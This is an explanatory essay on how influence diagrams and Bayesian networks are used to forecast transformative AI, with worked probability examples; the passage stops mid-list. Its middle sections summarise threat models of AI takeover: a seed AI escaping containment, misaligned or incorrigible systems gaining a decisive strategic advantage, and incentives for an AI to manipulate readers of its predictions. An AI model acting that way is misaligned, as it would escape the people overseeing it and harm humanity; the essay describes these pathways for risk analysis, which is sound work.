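# Probabilistic influence diagrams for forecasting transformative AI: what the arrows mean and what they do not

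## Background: forecasts drawn as graphs

A probabilistic influence diagram is a drawing of someone's beliefs about an uncertain subject. Boxes or ovals stand for claims, events and quantities. An arrow from one to another means that information about the first would change the probability of the second. Some forecasters of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) use these diagrams to show what their forecasts rest on and where they disagree. Some arrows also represent causes, but the notation does not require this, so an arrow that looks causal may not be.

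Forecasts of AI usually reach the public as a single number. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser concedes that the view behind the figure is "very contentious", but opponents can find little to argue with in the figure alone. Two critics may both answer "5%" for different reasons, one doubting that computing power will keep growing and the other that present methods can go much further.

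Some surveys ask separately how likely an event is and when it would happen. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and when that would happen if it did. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement. The median date, if agreement happens, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast, which assumes that agreement happens. A person who held exactly these median views would give AGI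 only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50), and would not reach 50% until some year between 2050 and 2065.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a much earlier date in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows the work down by much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. This is a different event from the panel's AGI, so 2027 and 2050 do not flatly contradict each other. Previously Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds that such a researcher would arrive before 2029. The group moved its forecast earlier largely because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic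 was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Several forecasts can also be wrong for the same reason. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility because four drivers of progress would all keep working. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that the drivers had held up but that several of his numbers had still been far too low. He had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he had expected 23% by the end of 2026, and they reached 53% a year early. He traces much of the error to his uncertainty about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, which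 often led him to put his numbers halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. A graph would show that uncertainty as one node with arrows to each of the affected forecasts, while a list of predictions makes the errors look separate.

### What "transformative" covers

The usual starting point is Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter this definition misread it, because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" has accustomed them to something much smaller. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was much larger than the change around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

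Other writers define "transformative" differently. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compare four definitions and find all of them somewhat ambiguous. One covers AI that could bring "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Another covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which arguably includes today's language models. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose separating three levels of change. A technology can irreversibly alter one important domain, as nuclear weapons altered war, spread through many sectors, as electricity did, or change the course of civilisation.

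Each node in the graph has to hold a claim definite enough to turn out true or false. If one forecaster compares "transformative" to electricity and another to the industrial revolution, their probabilities for "transformative AI by 2040" belong to different nodes, and averaging them doesn't give a probability for either claim.

### Nodes, arrows and probabilities

A probability in these graphs is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a particular person expects a claim to be true, given what they know. It isn't an observed frequency, because nobody can count how often transformative AI has arrived under given conditions. *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, a textbook chapter by Shachter, makes every probability depend on a "background state of information", which includes the person's beliefs, biases and life experience at one point in time.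 Shachter draws this state as a node, which one might label with the person's name or the date. Two well-informed people can therefore draw different graphs of the same subject, and one person may need to redraw their graph as their information changes.

A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. For claims A and B, where B has a probability above zero,

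P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

and one reads the left side as "the probability of A given B". The panel's 2050 is a date of this kind. It marks the year by which the median expert gives AGI a 50% chance, given that AGI comes before 2100 at all. Multiplying by the 80% removes the condition.

The AI Futures Project's change of mind can serve as a sketch with three nodes, simplified for illustration:

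- **Speed-up:** AI is already accelerating AI research a great deal.
- **Estimate:** METR's estimate of the acceleration comes out high.
- **Arrival:** a superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027.

Arrows run from Speed-up to Estimate and to Arrival, so Speed-up is the *parent* of both nodes and they are its *children*. A high estimate is evidence of a large speed-up, and a large speed-up makes arrival by the end of 2027 more probable. A forecaster who learns of a high estimate therefore raises the probability of Arrival, even though METR's publication of the figure does not help build an AI researcher.

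To calculate with the drawing, the forecaster must supply numbers. Speed-up has no parent, so it needs only one probability. Estimate and Arrival need two each, one if the speed-up is large and one if it is not. With those five numbers, the drawing is a *Bayesian network*, a graph in which every node has a probability distribution for each combination of its parents' values. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same definition to AI-assisted cyberattacks, with one network for each risk scenario. A node can be a yes-or-no claim or a quantity with a range of possible values, such as a date, a cost or a benchmark score.

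No path along the arrows may lead back to its starting point. A graph that obeys this rule is a *directed acyclic graph*, or DAG, and its nodes can be assessed in order, each one after its parents. Feedback, such as better AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, would break the rule if each variable had only one node. Shachter solves the same problem for prices and quantities, which influence each other in a market, by drawing separate nodes for each period, so that the loop becomes a sequence in time.

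### From decision trees to Bayesian networks

The idea of splitting up a joint probability along the arrows of a graph is older than the terms "influence diagram" and "Bayesian network". Shachter notes that people usually credit it to Wright (1921, 1934) and Good (1961). The influence diagram came out of decision analysis, which helps people choose under uncertainty by setting down their options, probabilities and preferences.

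Decision analysts had long used decision trees. A decision tree gives every possible course of events its own branch, so ten yes-or-no uncertainties produce 1,024 separate paths. In the mid-1970s Ronald Howard, James Matheson and colleagues devised the influence diagram, which needs only one node for each uncertainty. It replaced what *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005) calls "awkward manipulations of decision trees". *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) presents it as a formal description that computers can process and "people in all walks of life" can understand.

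Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* cites a 1976 report that the two wrote with three co-authors at SRI International, a research institute, under a contract with the US defence research agency DARPA. The paper circulated as a technical report from 1981 but did not appear in a journal until 2005, when the computer scientist Eric Horvitz included it in a special issue. In *From the Guest Editor*, Horvitz (2005) writes that the diagrams "shine most brightly" as a way of communicating with people who are not experts in the method.

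Shachter's opening example, about bidding for contracts, shows how a diagram can expose a hidden assumption. The accepted model, published in 1956, had an error buried in its mathematics: it assumed that once a company knows its own bid, its competitors' bids hold no further information about the contract's value. In the corrected model of 1971, the contract's true value is the parent of every bid. Low bids from competitors are then evidence of a low value, and winning the auction is a sign that the winner bid too much. By then the error had cost oil companies many extra millions of dollars in leases on the Gulf Coast. Shachter finds it disturbing, in hindsight, that nobody noticed sooner, but the people who caught the error did so by analysing bidding patterns, before influence diagrams existed. The example shows that the assumption is easy to see once somebody has drawn it, but doesn't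 establish that a drawing would have caught the error.

Bayesian networks come from computer science. Judea Pearl formalised them in the 1980s as a language for probabilistic reasoning, and later added a mathematics for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions. Looking back, Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, names four features that make such graphs useful:

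- Probabilities are modular, so that a person can revise the numbers at one node and leave the rest alone.
- There are systematic methods for constructing the graph.
- The graph explicitly encodes which variables are independent of which.
- There are efficient procedures for inference, that is, for working out what new evidence implies for the other nodes.

In Pearl's account, the first influence diagrams had only a "mild influence" on research into automated reasoning because they lacked a formal underpinning for all four features. Bayesian networks took those features as their definition and became the centre of the field. Pearl is not a neutral judge, and a companion piece, *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, credits Howard and Matheson with a "substantial impact" on AI research. The two assessments may differ partly because Pearl considers research into automated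 reasoning, while the companion piece covers AI research in general and includes indirect influences and the use of the diagrams to model decisions. Pearl's list is also a useful test for forecasting, because people can't use a map of the AI debate to work out how new evidence should change the forecast unless the map has these features.

Researchers have since applied these methods to AI. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) offered an early model for risk and decision analysis. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, mapped disagreements among safety researchers, and *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) expanded it into a much larger software model. Recent work focuses more on misuse. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026),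 which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, identifies two main advantages of Bayesian networks. They can represent an attack whose later stages depend on the success of earlier ones, while simpler risk models often treat the stages as nearly independent. They also let analysts update an estimate as test results and incidents come in.

The method is also attractive because it does not need a record of past disasters. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives this as a reason to use it for unprecedented events. However, expert judgement has to replace the missing data, and Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts among the method's main weaknesses.

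### Three uses of the name

In the strict sense, an influence diagram is a Bayesian network that also has decision nodes, which represent what the decision maker controls, and value nodes, which represent what she cares about. In Shachter's example, she is choosing a holiday activity. Arrows run from the weather to the forecast, from the forecast to the choice of activity, and from both the weather and the activity to her satisfaction. The arrow into the choice means that she will see the forecast before she chooses. To solve the diagram, she finds the activity with the highest expected satisfaction for each possible forecast. Anything downstream of a decision must be something the decision can affect, or there would be no point in deliberating. The other arrows don't have to be causal, as long as the diagram represents the probabilities correctly.

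Most graphs in AI forecasting contain only uncertain nodes, which represent claims that bear on one another, and have no decision or value nodes. Such a graph is a Bayesian network, or the skeleton of one if nobody has yet supplied the probabilities. Other names include belief network, relevance diagram, knowledge map and, confusingly, causal probabilistic network. "Influence diagram" persists as a loose label, perhaps partly because of software. MTAIR used a program called Analytica, whose maker, Lumina, applies the term to diagrams built from general variables, chance variables, decisions and a final valuation. In Lumina's *Simple influence diagram*, the decision node is labelled "What do we do?" and the valuation "How do we like it?". The software's users would still call a diagram an influence diagram if it contained only general and chance variables.

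The *causal influence diagram* comes from a different line of research, on the incentives of AI systems. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) keeps the decision and value nodes, but requires every arrow to be causal and makes the AI system the decision maker. In one example, a program recommends how many calories a person should eat, with the person's fitness as its goal. The right answer depends on physical activity, which the program cannot measure, so it relies on a step count. The graph alone is enough to show that the program has an incentive to observe physical activity directly. It has no incentive to observe an estimate of walking distance based solely on the step count, because the estimate adds no information to the count.

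A second result identifies what a system may have an incentive to control. This matters if, for instance, a question-answering system could make its predictions come true by influencing the people who read them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) extends the method with a test for whether an agent can influence its own goal through a particular variable. These questions concern how a given system would behave, and answering them does not require an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive.

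## Maps of the AI debate and what their makers say the arrows mean

Barrett and Baum, Cottier and Shah, and the MTAIR project all graphed the debate over whether advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, but their arrows mean different things. In Barrett and Baum's graph, an arrow shows which events an intervention would affect. In Cottier and Shah's, it shows which conclusion a consideration favors, and in MTAIR's, it shows that one estimate depends on another.

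### A fault tree with interventions

Barrett and Baum model a single route to disaster, in which people build a "seed AI" that improves its own hardware or software until it far exceeds human intelligence and can take control of the world. Most of their diagram is a fault tree, a tool that engineers use to study the safety of nuclear power plants. The analyst starts from an outcome to avoid, called the "top event" (Jackson and colleagues give the example of damage to a reactor core), and works down through the failures, human errors and outside events that could combine to cause it. Logic gates join the levels. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events directly below it happen, while an event above an OR gate happens if any one of them does.

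The top event here is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, and six conditions must all hold for it to occur:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People build a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Plain vertical lines connect the parts of the tree. Each arrow starts from one of five interventions, such as review boards for risky research or restrictions built into the AI. Review boards have a separate arrow to each type of seed AI project because they may restrain some types better than others. A board could probably find and stop a large dedicated project more easily than an AI that emerged from networks already in use, such as the internet. Encouraging safety research has 30 separate influences on the tree, because the model includes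 three approaches to safe goals, each of which can fail in five ways, either before or during takeoff.

These arrows are causal, or at least they start from an action a government, company or funder could take. The vertical lines are harder to classify. Barrett and Baum write that the lower node is "at fault for causing" the upper one, but some of their gates only divide a category into its parts and involve no causation. For example, limits on takeoff fail if the limits on either fast or slow takeoff fail, "simply because these are the two types of takeoff".

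Barrett and Baum drew some gates labelled "AND/OR?" because it isn't clear whether an AI's goals would be safe if just one of several safety measures worked, or only if all of them did. The choice of gate can affect the result more than the probabilities do. Suppose each of four measures has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough, the goals are unsafe only if all four fail, and the chance of that is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If all four are necessary, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gates its own probability, but they supply no probabilities for the gates or anything else. Each node is either true or false. Jackson and colleagues wrote ten years later that people still contest both the structure of such scenarios and the values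 of the key parameters.

### Flows of evidence and a "clutter budget"

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Cottier and Shah turned disputed points into questions to help researchers find out where they disagreed. One is whether the first AGI will be best understood as a single agent pursuing goals. Another is whether present machine-learning methods will scale up to AGI without fundamental changes. Some arrows are labelled Yes, No or Defer, with a line of reasoning beside them. "Defer" is for people who think a question isn't yet clear enough to answer, as some do about what it would mean for an AI to be an agent.

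The arrows stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations, not absolute logical implications". Cottier and Shah warn against following an arrow blindly, since readers may disagree with the reasoning next to it. These relations are much looser than a logic gate, and some have no place in a probability model. Some boxes are research approaches, which are neither true nor false. Someone who doubts that present methods will scale has a reason to work on the foundations of intelligence instead, but that is advice about what to do. The notes also describe a feedback loop. People who propose to build safe AGI with present methods should believe that the methods scale, and the more workable proposals they find, the stronger the evidence that the methods scale. A Bayesian network cannot have arrows in both directions between the same two nodes.

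In the comments under the post, a reader asked why an arrow ran from agent-like AI to a scenario in which AI outcompetes humans economically. The explanation seemed to the reader to fit another box better, "target loading fails", which means roughly that the procedure for making an AI behave as intended doesn't work. Cottier answered that a few months had passed and he couldn't be certain of the original reason, which he had not written down in detail. As he now understood it, AI systems that outcompete people are to some extent optimising against them, and goal-directedness "enables/worsens this". This is a causal reason, but the arrow officially stands for evidence or a soft relation.

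He accepted that an arrow to "target loading fails" might make sense. He had left it out because the connection did not seem strong enough to fit within the diagram's "clutter budget".

Cottier left out an arrow between two things that he thought were somewhat connected. That is a reasonable way to keep a diagram readable, but in the strict notation, arrows into uncertain nodes assert conditional independence "by their absence", as Heckerman and Shachter put it in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (2013). Anyone who wanted to attach probabilities to Cottier's diagram would therefore have to check the pairs of boxes without an arrow as well as the pairs with one.

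### MTAIR's model

The MTAIR team, which included Cottier, set out to turn this informal drawing into a quantitative model. It began with a year's funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, a sequence of eight posts, presents a preliminary version of the model, partly to collect readers' criticism as a form of expert feedback.

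The team uses arrows to represent "probabilistic influence" and adds that the model is "not a causal model per se". It draws an arrow for a causal relationship only where doing so helps with a probability estimate. Elsewhere the team describes the arrows as showing the direction of inference in the model. In practice this is the order of calculation. For an arrow from A to B, the software calculates A first and uses the result to calculate B.

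The central forecast is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The team defines this as machines that, individually or collectively, can perform almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or can quickly learn to. They avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "transformative AI" because some people think those terms build in assumptions about what intelligence is or what advanced AI will look like.

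In the model, a plain oval or rounded box is a variable node, which holds a hypothesis, a point of disagreement or a quantity. A box with a bold outline is a module, which opens to show a smaller graph with its own nodes and arrows. Small squares stand for AND, OR and NOT. A name in italics marks an alias, a copy of a node from elsewhere in the model, used to avoid drawing a long arrow across the screen. Colours group related nodes but have no formal meaning.

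Aliases can make the arrows misleading. The Analytica software draws an arrow between two modules when a node in one influences a node in the other. It also draws one when a module contains an alias of a node from the other. Suppose a node in Module 1 influences a node in Module 2, and Module 1 also displays an alias from Module 2. Analytica then draws a two-way arrow, although the influence runs only from Module 1 to Module 2. The underlying model has no loops, but a reader who sees only the top level could easily conclude that it does.

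The inputs on the left of that top level are progress in hardware, AI and neuroscience, the possibility of a race to build HLMI, and a module of analogies and general assumptions about intelligence. They help determine when HLMI arrives and what kind it is. The middle of the model covers takeoff, meaning how fast and how abruptly capabilities grow around and after HLMI arrives, and the risk that training produces a system with its own objective, different from the intended one. Safety research programmes run along the top and feed into the later stages.

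The failure modes are on the right. In "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI", one system or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to overpower any opposition, and causes an existential catastrophe. In "Loss of Control", nobody gains such an advantage, but humanity loses control of the future, either gradually or in a sudden collapse. The team treats these outcomes as points of no return, after which catastrophe is very likely, and doesn't model the catastrophes in detail.

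### From the human brain to a catastrophe

The module on paths to HLMI covers six specific methods for building it and has a catch-all for others. One method is to run something like natural selection on computers until general intelligence evolves. A single chain of nodes leads from a fact about the human brain to a date for this method:

1. **Evidence from the brain.** The human brain may or may not look like a scaled-up version of an ordinary primate brain.
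2. **Hard step.** If it does, evolution is less likely to have faced some very improbable step between the first neurons and human intelligence.
3. **Hard paths hypothesis.** This is the hypothesis that environments rarely select for general intelligence in a straightforward way. It is less probable if there was no hard step.
4. **Suitable environment.** If the hypothesis is false, researchers can more easily create an environment or dataset in which intelligence would evolve.
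5. **Evolved HLMI.** The model assumes that HLMI arrives by this method on the first date when both a suitable environment and enough hardware exist.

The hard step also affects the last stage by another route, because it changes how much hardware is enough. The model estimates the computation needed to evolve HLMI as

(B + E) × L / S.

B is the computation that all nervous systems performed from the first neurons to humans, and E is the computation it would take to simulate their surroundings. Earlier estimates usually neglected E, but the team includes it because a small worm's surroundings might take more computation to simulate than its few neurons do. S is a speed-up factor, included because engineers might outdo natural selection. L corrects for luck. It equals 1 if there was no hard step, or if the only hard part was having an environment as unusual as Earth's. Otherwise it is larger,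 because evolution on Earth may have reached intelligence much sooner than one should expect on a similar planet.

The other methods have a broadly similar structure, with some additions. Brain emulation, for example, must also overcome legal and social barriers. If Hᵢ is the date when method i has enough hardware and Sᵢ the date when its other requirements are in place, the arrival date is roughly

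T = min over i of max(Hᵢ, Sᵢ).

The maximum acts as an AND gate, since a method has to wait for its last requirement, and the minimum acts as an OR gate, since the first method to succeed sets the date. Both introduce errors, because the earliest of several uncertain dates tends to be an estimate that is too early, and the latest tends to be one that is too late. The team points out both biases but doesn't know which is larger and corrects for neither. It then takes a weighted combination of this result and results from other forecasting methods, such as extrapolating the rate at which AI automates work.

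The chain continues to the failure modes. An earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research to succeed. If the research fails, HLMI is more likely to be incorrigible, meaning that people cannot correct it when it misbehaves. In the model, misaligned HLMI occurs if HLMI exists, nobody has aligned it in advance, and nobody can correct course afterwards. If the leading project is misaligned and achieves a decisive strategic advantage, the result is Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI.

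Along this chain, discovering that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain would somewhat raise the estimated probability of catastrophe. The discovery would suggest that HLMI is easier to evolve and may come sooner, but it would not itself bring HLMI closer.

### Four kinds of arrow

The arrows in MTAIR fall into at least four kinds, although all of them look the same on the screen.

| Kind of arrow | From | To | Reason for the arrow |
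|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a claim | The human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain | Evolution faced a hard step | The brain holds clues to how it evolved |
| Cause of an event | Major governments race to build HLMI | A large government project exists | Rivalry would lead a state to spend heavily, perhaps 1% of the richest country's GDP |
| Logical or definitional component | Project budget and cost of computing | Computing power available to the project | The amount available is the budget divided by the cost per unit |
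| Effect of a safety agenda | A line of safety research succeeds | HLMI is incorrigible | Working methods would let people correct the system |

In the evidence example, the arrow runs backward in time, from the brain as it is now to its evolution hundreds of millions of years ago. It therefore can't represent a cause, but it is correct under the team's rule because learning about the brain should change a person's view of its history.

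Once the budget and the price are fixed, division gives the computing power with no uncertainty left over, so the budget example involves neither evidence nor a causal process. The AND and OR squares work the same way.

Safety agendas could also count as causes, but they deserve a separate row because a funder or researcher would look there for something to do. Barrett and Baum start the corresponding arrow from a decision to encourage safety research, while MTAIR starts it from the success of that research, which nobody can simply choose. The MTAIR team also says that, for many of the agendas, it was still working out how they were supposed to help, and that it modelled their effects only approximately.

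The part of the model that covers failure modes contains all four kinds of arrow. Analogies with organisms, companies and states serve as evidence about whether HLMI would seek influence over people. Faster economic growth after HLMI would widen the leading project's advantage over its rivals, which is a causal claim. "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI" is the logical combination of a misaligned leading project and a decisive advantage. The success of safety research affects whether HLMI is incorrigible. Readers have to use the accompanying text to tell which kind each arrow is.

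Some arrows fit the scheme badly. The model includes several estimates of the computation needed to train HLMI, one of which starts from the size of the human genome. If the genome's small size suggests that the brain has a simple design, the model gives this estimate more weight. Another node represents whether hardware progress is the main driver of better algorithms. If it is, the model extrapolates algorithmic progress from growth in computing power instead of from the passage of time. These arrows express judgements about which forecasting method to trust, which are evidence only in a loose sense.

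The team left out some arrows because a graph without loops handles feedback poorly, so a missing arrow isn't always a claim that two quantities are independent. For example, the team thinks that AI short of HLMI might affect economic growth, and that spending on hardware and the cost of hardware might affect each other.

Despite the team's explicit statement, people who build on MTAIR can still read its arrows as causal. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 student thesis that aims to automate the approach, lists "Directed edges embody causal relationships" among the advantages of Bayesian networks for modelling AI risk. It also calls one of MTAIR's figures a "causal graph". Some of MTAIR's arrows would count as causal, but the arrow from the brain to the hard step would not.

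### How much of the model has numbers

In 2021 the team divided its work into a qualitative map, which was well under way, and a quantitative model, which was still largely at the planning stage. The team planned for experts to supply probabilities, which users could replace with their own. The software would then run a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing random values for the uncertain inputs and recording how often each outcome occurred. A finished model could give a rough probability that transformative AI would arrive by a certain date, or that a particular approach would prevent a catastrophe.

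Some parts did get formulas and trial numbers. One of these ignores how AI works and asks how long comparable projects have taken. The trial list contains nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer. Two of the three succeeded, in a combined total of about 88 years of serious effort, which gives a base rate of 2/88, or about 2.3% a year. The chance that HLMI arrives in a given year, if it has not arrived already, is then

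P = 1 / (Y + m),

where Y is the number of years since the pursuit began, which the team dates to 1956. The team chooses m so that the chance of success reaches 50% after the time that the base rate implies, here about 44 years, which makes m about 44 as well. For 2022 the result is 1/(66 + 44), or about 0.9%.

The team calls the example "dubious", and the result depends heavily on the comparison chosen. If HLMI is compared with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and the count starts in 1840, the same formula gives about 0.3%. A more basic limitation is that the formula does not account for progress in AI systems. Applied to 2026, the first version gives 1/(70 + 44), still about 0.9%, because the only new information it uses is that four more years have passed without HLMI. The team planned a variant that counts doublings of computing power instead of years, and meant the whole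 method to be only one contributor to the final forecast.

The team had only a rough idea for other parts. It did not know how to model the software needed for systems that combine machine learning with hand-written symbolic rules, so it used a very simple assumption and asked readers for suggestions.

One reader urged the team to let people enter their own numbers and see the results. Englander, who worked on the project at the Johns Hopkins laboratory, replied that the software could already do this. The team had built a dashboard for it but had not yet shown it. He added that they had not yet done much of the quantitative work or begun formally questioning experts. At the end of the sequence, the team had tested its questioning methods only on its own members.

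The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022. Its abstract describes an "initial software-based implementation that can incorporate probability estimates", but gives no probability for HLMI by any date or for any of the failure modes. A team member told a reader that the model was available privately.

Later sources on the project do not include a completed version. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* appeared in Englander's list of posts about two years after the sequence began. It also uses Analytica and puts probability distributions on its uncertainties, but it is a new model based on how Joe Carlsmith breaks down the problem in his argument about the risks of unaligned AI. Another contributor, Martin, describes himself in his online profile as "formerly of the MTAIR project". The team had published a detailed structure and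 built software that could run calculations on it, but these later sources contain no sign that experts ever supplied the probabilities for the whole map.

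## What an arrow and a missing arrow say about probabilities

MTAIR draws the same arrow for evidence, causes, definitions and research agendas. A Bayesian network allows this because its arrows only determine how a joint distribution splits into smaller pieces. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values the nodes can take, so anyone who has it can calculate any probability involving those nodes, such as how probable one claim becomes if another turns out to be true.

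### From the chain rule to the graph

The definition of conditional probability, rearranged, gives P(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁). Repeating the step for a third variable, a fourth and so on gives the chain rule:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The chain rule holds for any variables in any order. Its graph has an arrow into each node from every node earlier in the order. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II*, an online tutorial, calls such a graph complete and explains that it involves no modelling assumptions. But a complete graph requires a very large number of probabilities, such as 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, for ten yes-or-no nodes.

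Modellers reduce that number by leaving arrows out. Suppose that the order puts every parent before its children. To leave out the arrow from an earlier node to xᵢ is to claim that, for someone who already knows the values of xᵢ's parents, the earlier node holds no further information about xᵢ. This is a claim of conditional independence. If it holds for all the missing arrows, each factor P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) shrinks to P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ), and the chain rule becomes

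P(x₁, …, xₙ) = product over i of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

This formula is the graph's factorisation. If none of the ten nodes has more than two parents, the formula needs at most 35 probabilities. A forecaster can also fill in the nodes one at a time without contradiction, because every set of parent-child distributions corresponds to exactly one joint distribution that respects the graph's independences (Dawid, 2024, *What Is a Causal Graph?*).

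The diagram's firm claims are in its missing arrows, because a drawn arrow only permits dependence. Shachter writes that a network makes "strong assertions about conditional irrelevance but weak ones about relevance". In his example, two coin spins decide a prize, and an arrow runs from each spin to the prize. If both coins are fair and the contestant wins when they match, seeing one coin leaves her chance of winning at 50%, but seeing both tells her whether she has won. People usually explain an arrow by saying that learning about one node changes the probability of the other. This is slightly too strong, because it also requires the assumption, which statisticians call faithfulness, that connected variables really are correlated.

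### A benchmark and a forecast

An invented example with three yes-or-no claims shows how the formula works:

- **C:** scaling up AI systems keeps paying off. P(C) = 0.5.
- **B:** AI passes a given test by 2028. The probability is 0.8 if C is true and 0.2 if it is false.
- **T:** transformative AI arrives by 2035. The probability is 0.6 if C is true and 0.1 if it is false.

Arrows run from C to B and from C to T, with none between B and T. The joint probability is therefore P(C) × P(B | C) × P(T | C), which takes five numbers to specify. A complete graph of the same three claims would take seven, because T would need a separate probability for each combination of C and B.

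Before the test, the forecast averages over the two possibilities for scaling:

P(T) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

Now suppose that AI passes. The chance that C is true and AI passes is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the chance that C is false and AI passes anyway is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The total chance of a pass is therefore 0.50, and the probability of C after a pass is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. That gives

P(T | B) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50.

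If AI fails, the same steps reduce the probability of C to 0.2, and

P(T | not B) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20.

The test result moves the forecast from 35% to 50% or 20% only because it is evidence about scaling. Passing the test does nothing to bring about transformative AI. A forecaster who already knew that scaling would keep working would put T at 60% whatever the result.

A critic could object to that last step because the test may measure an ability that transformative AI would need. A pass would then raise the probability of T even if we already knew that scaling works. The critic's graph has an extra arrow from B to T and needs four probabilities for T. Suppose these are 0.65 if C and B are both true, 0.40 if only C is, 0.18 if only B is, and 0.08 if neither is. Averaged over the test results, they still give T a probability of 0.6 when C is true and 0.1 when it is false, so the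 critic agrees with all five of the original numbers and with the overall 35%. But because of the extra arrow, the critic would move to about 56% after a pass and 14% after a failure.

### Turning the arrow round

Suppose that the original forecaster decides to leave scaling out of the picture and draws only the test and the outcome, with an arrow from B to T. The graph needs P(B) = 0.50, P(T | B) = 0.50 and P(T | not B) = 0.20, all of which come from the calculation above. The forecaster could equally well draw the arrow from T to B. That graph needs P(T) = 0.35 and two probabilities that come from Bayes' theorem:

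P(B | T) = 0.25 / 0.35 ≈ 0.71, and P(B | not T) = 0.25 / 0.65 ≈ 0.38.

Both graphs give the same joint distribution, apart from rounding in the products:

| Combination | Arrow from B to T | Arrow from T to B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes, transformative AI arrives | 0.50 × 0.50 | 0.35 × 0.71 | 0.25 |
| AI passes, it does not arrive | 0.50 × 0.50 | 0.65 × 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AI fails, it arrives | 0.50 × 0.20 | 0.35 × 0.29 | 0.10 |
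| AI fails, it does not arrive | 0.50 × 0.80 | 0.65 × 0.62 | 0.40 |

The two drawings are equally correct, and neither arrow stands for a cause. The arrow from T to B can't, because it runs from 2035 back to 2028. The arrow from B to T runs forward in time, but in this example the two claims are connected only because both depend on scaling.

Reversing an arrow in a larger graph can add new arrows. Shachter describes a patient who takes an HIV test. Arrows run from her risk behaviour to her infection status, from her infection status to the test result, and from the type of test to the result. To reverse the arrow between infection and result, one multiplies their conditional distributions, sums the product over infection to get a new distribution for the result, and divides the product by that distribution to get a new one for infection. Each node inherits the other's parents, so the result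 gains an arrow from risk behaviour and infection gains one from the type of test. The arrow from type of test to infection is needed because the probability of infection given a positive result depends on how often that type of test gives false positives, even though the choice of test does not affect whether she is infected. An arrow can be reversed only if no other path along the arrows leads from its start to its end, because otherwise the reversal would create a loop.

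### Which graphs are equivalent

Three nodes joined by two arrows can form one of three patterns:

- **Chain (A → B → C).** A and C usually carry information about each other, but become independent for someone who knows B. Shachter's example is a stock's value yesterday, today and tomorrow. For a person who knows today's value, yesterday's is no help in predicting tomorrow's.
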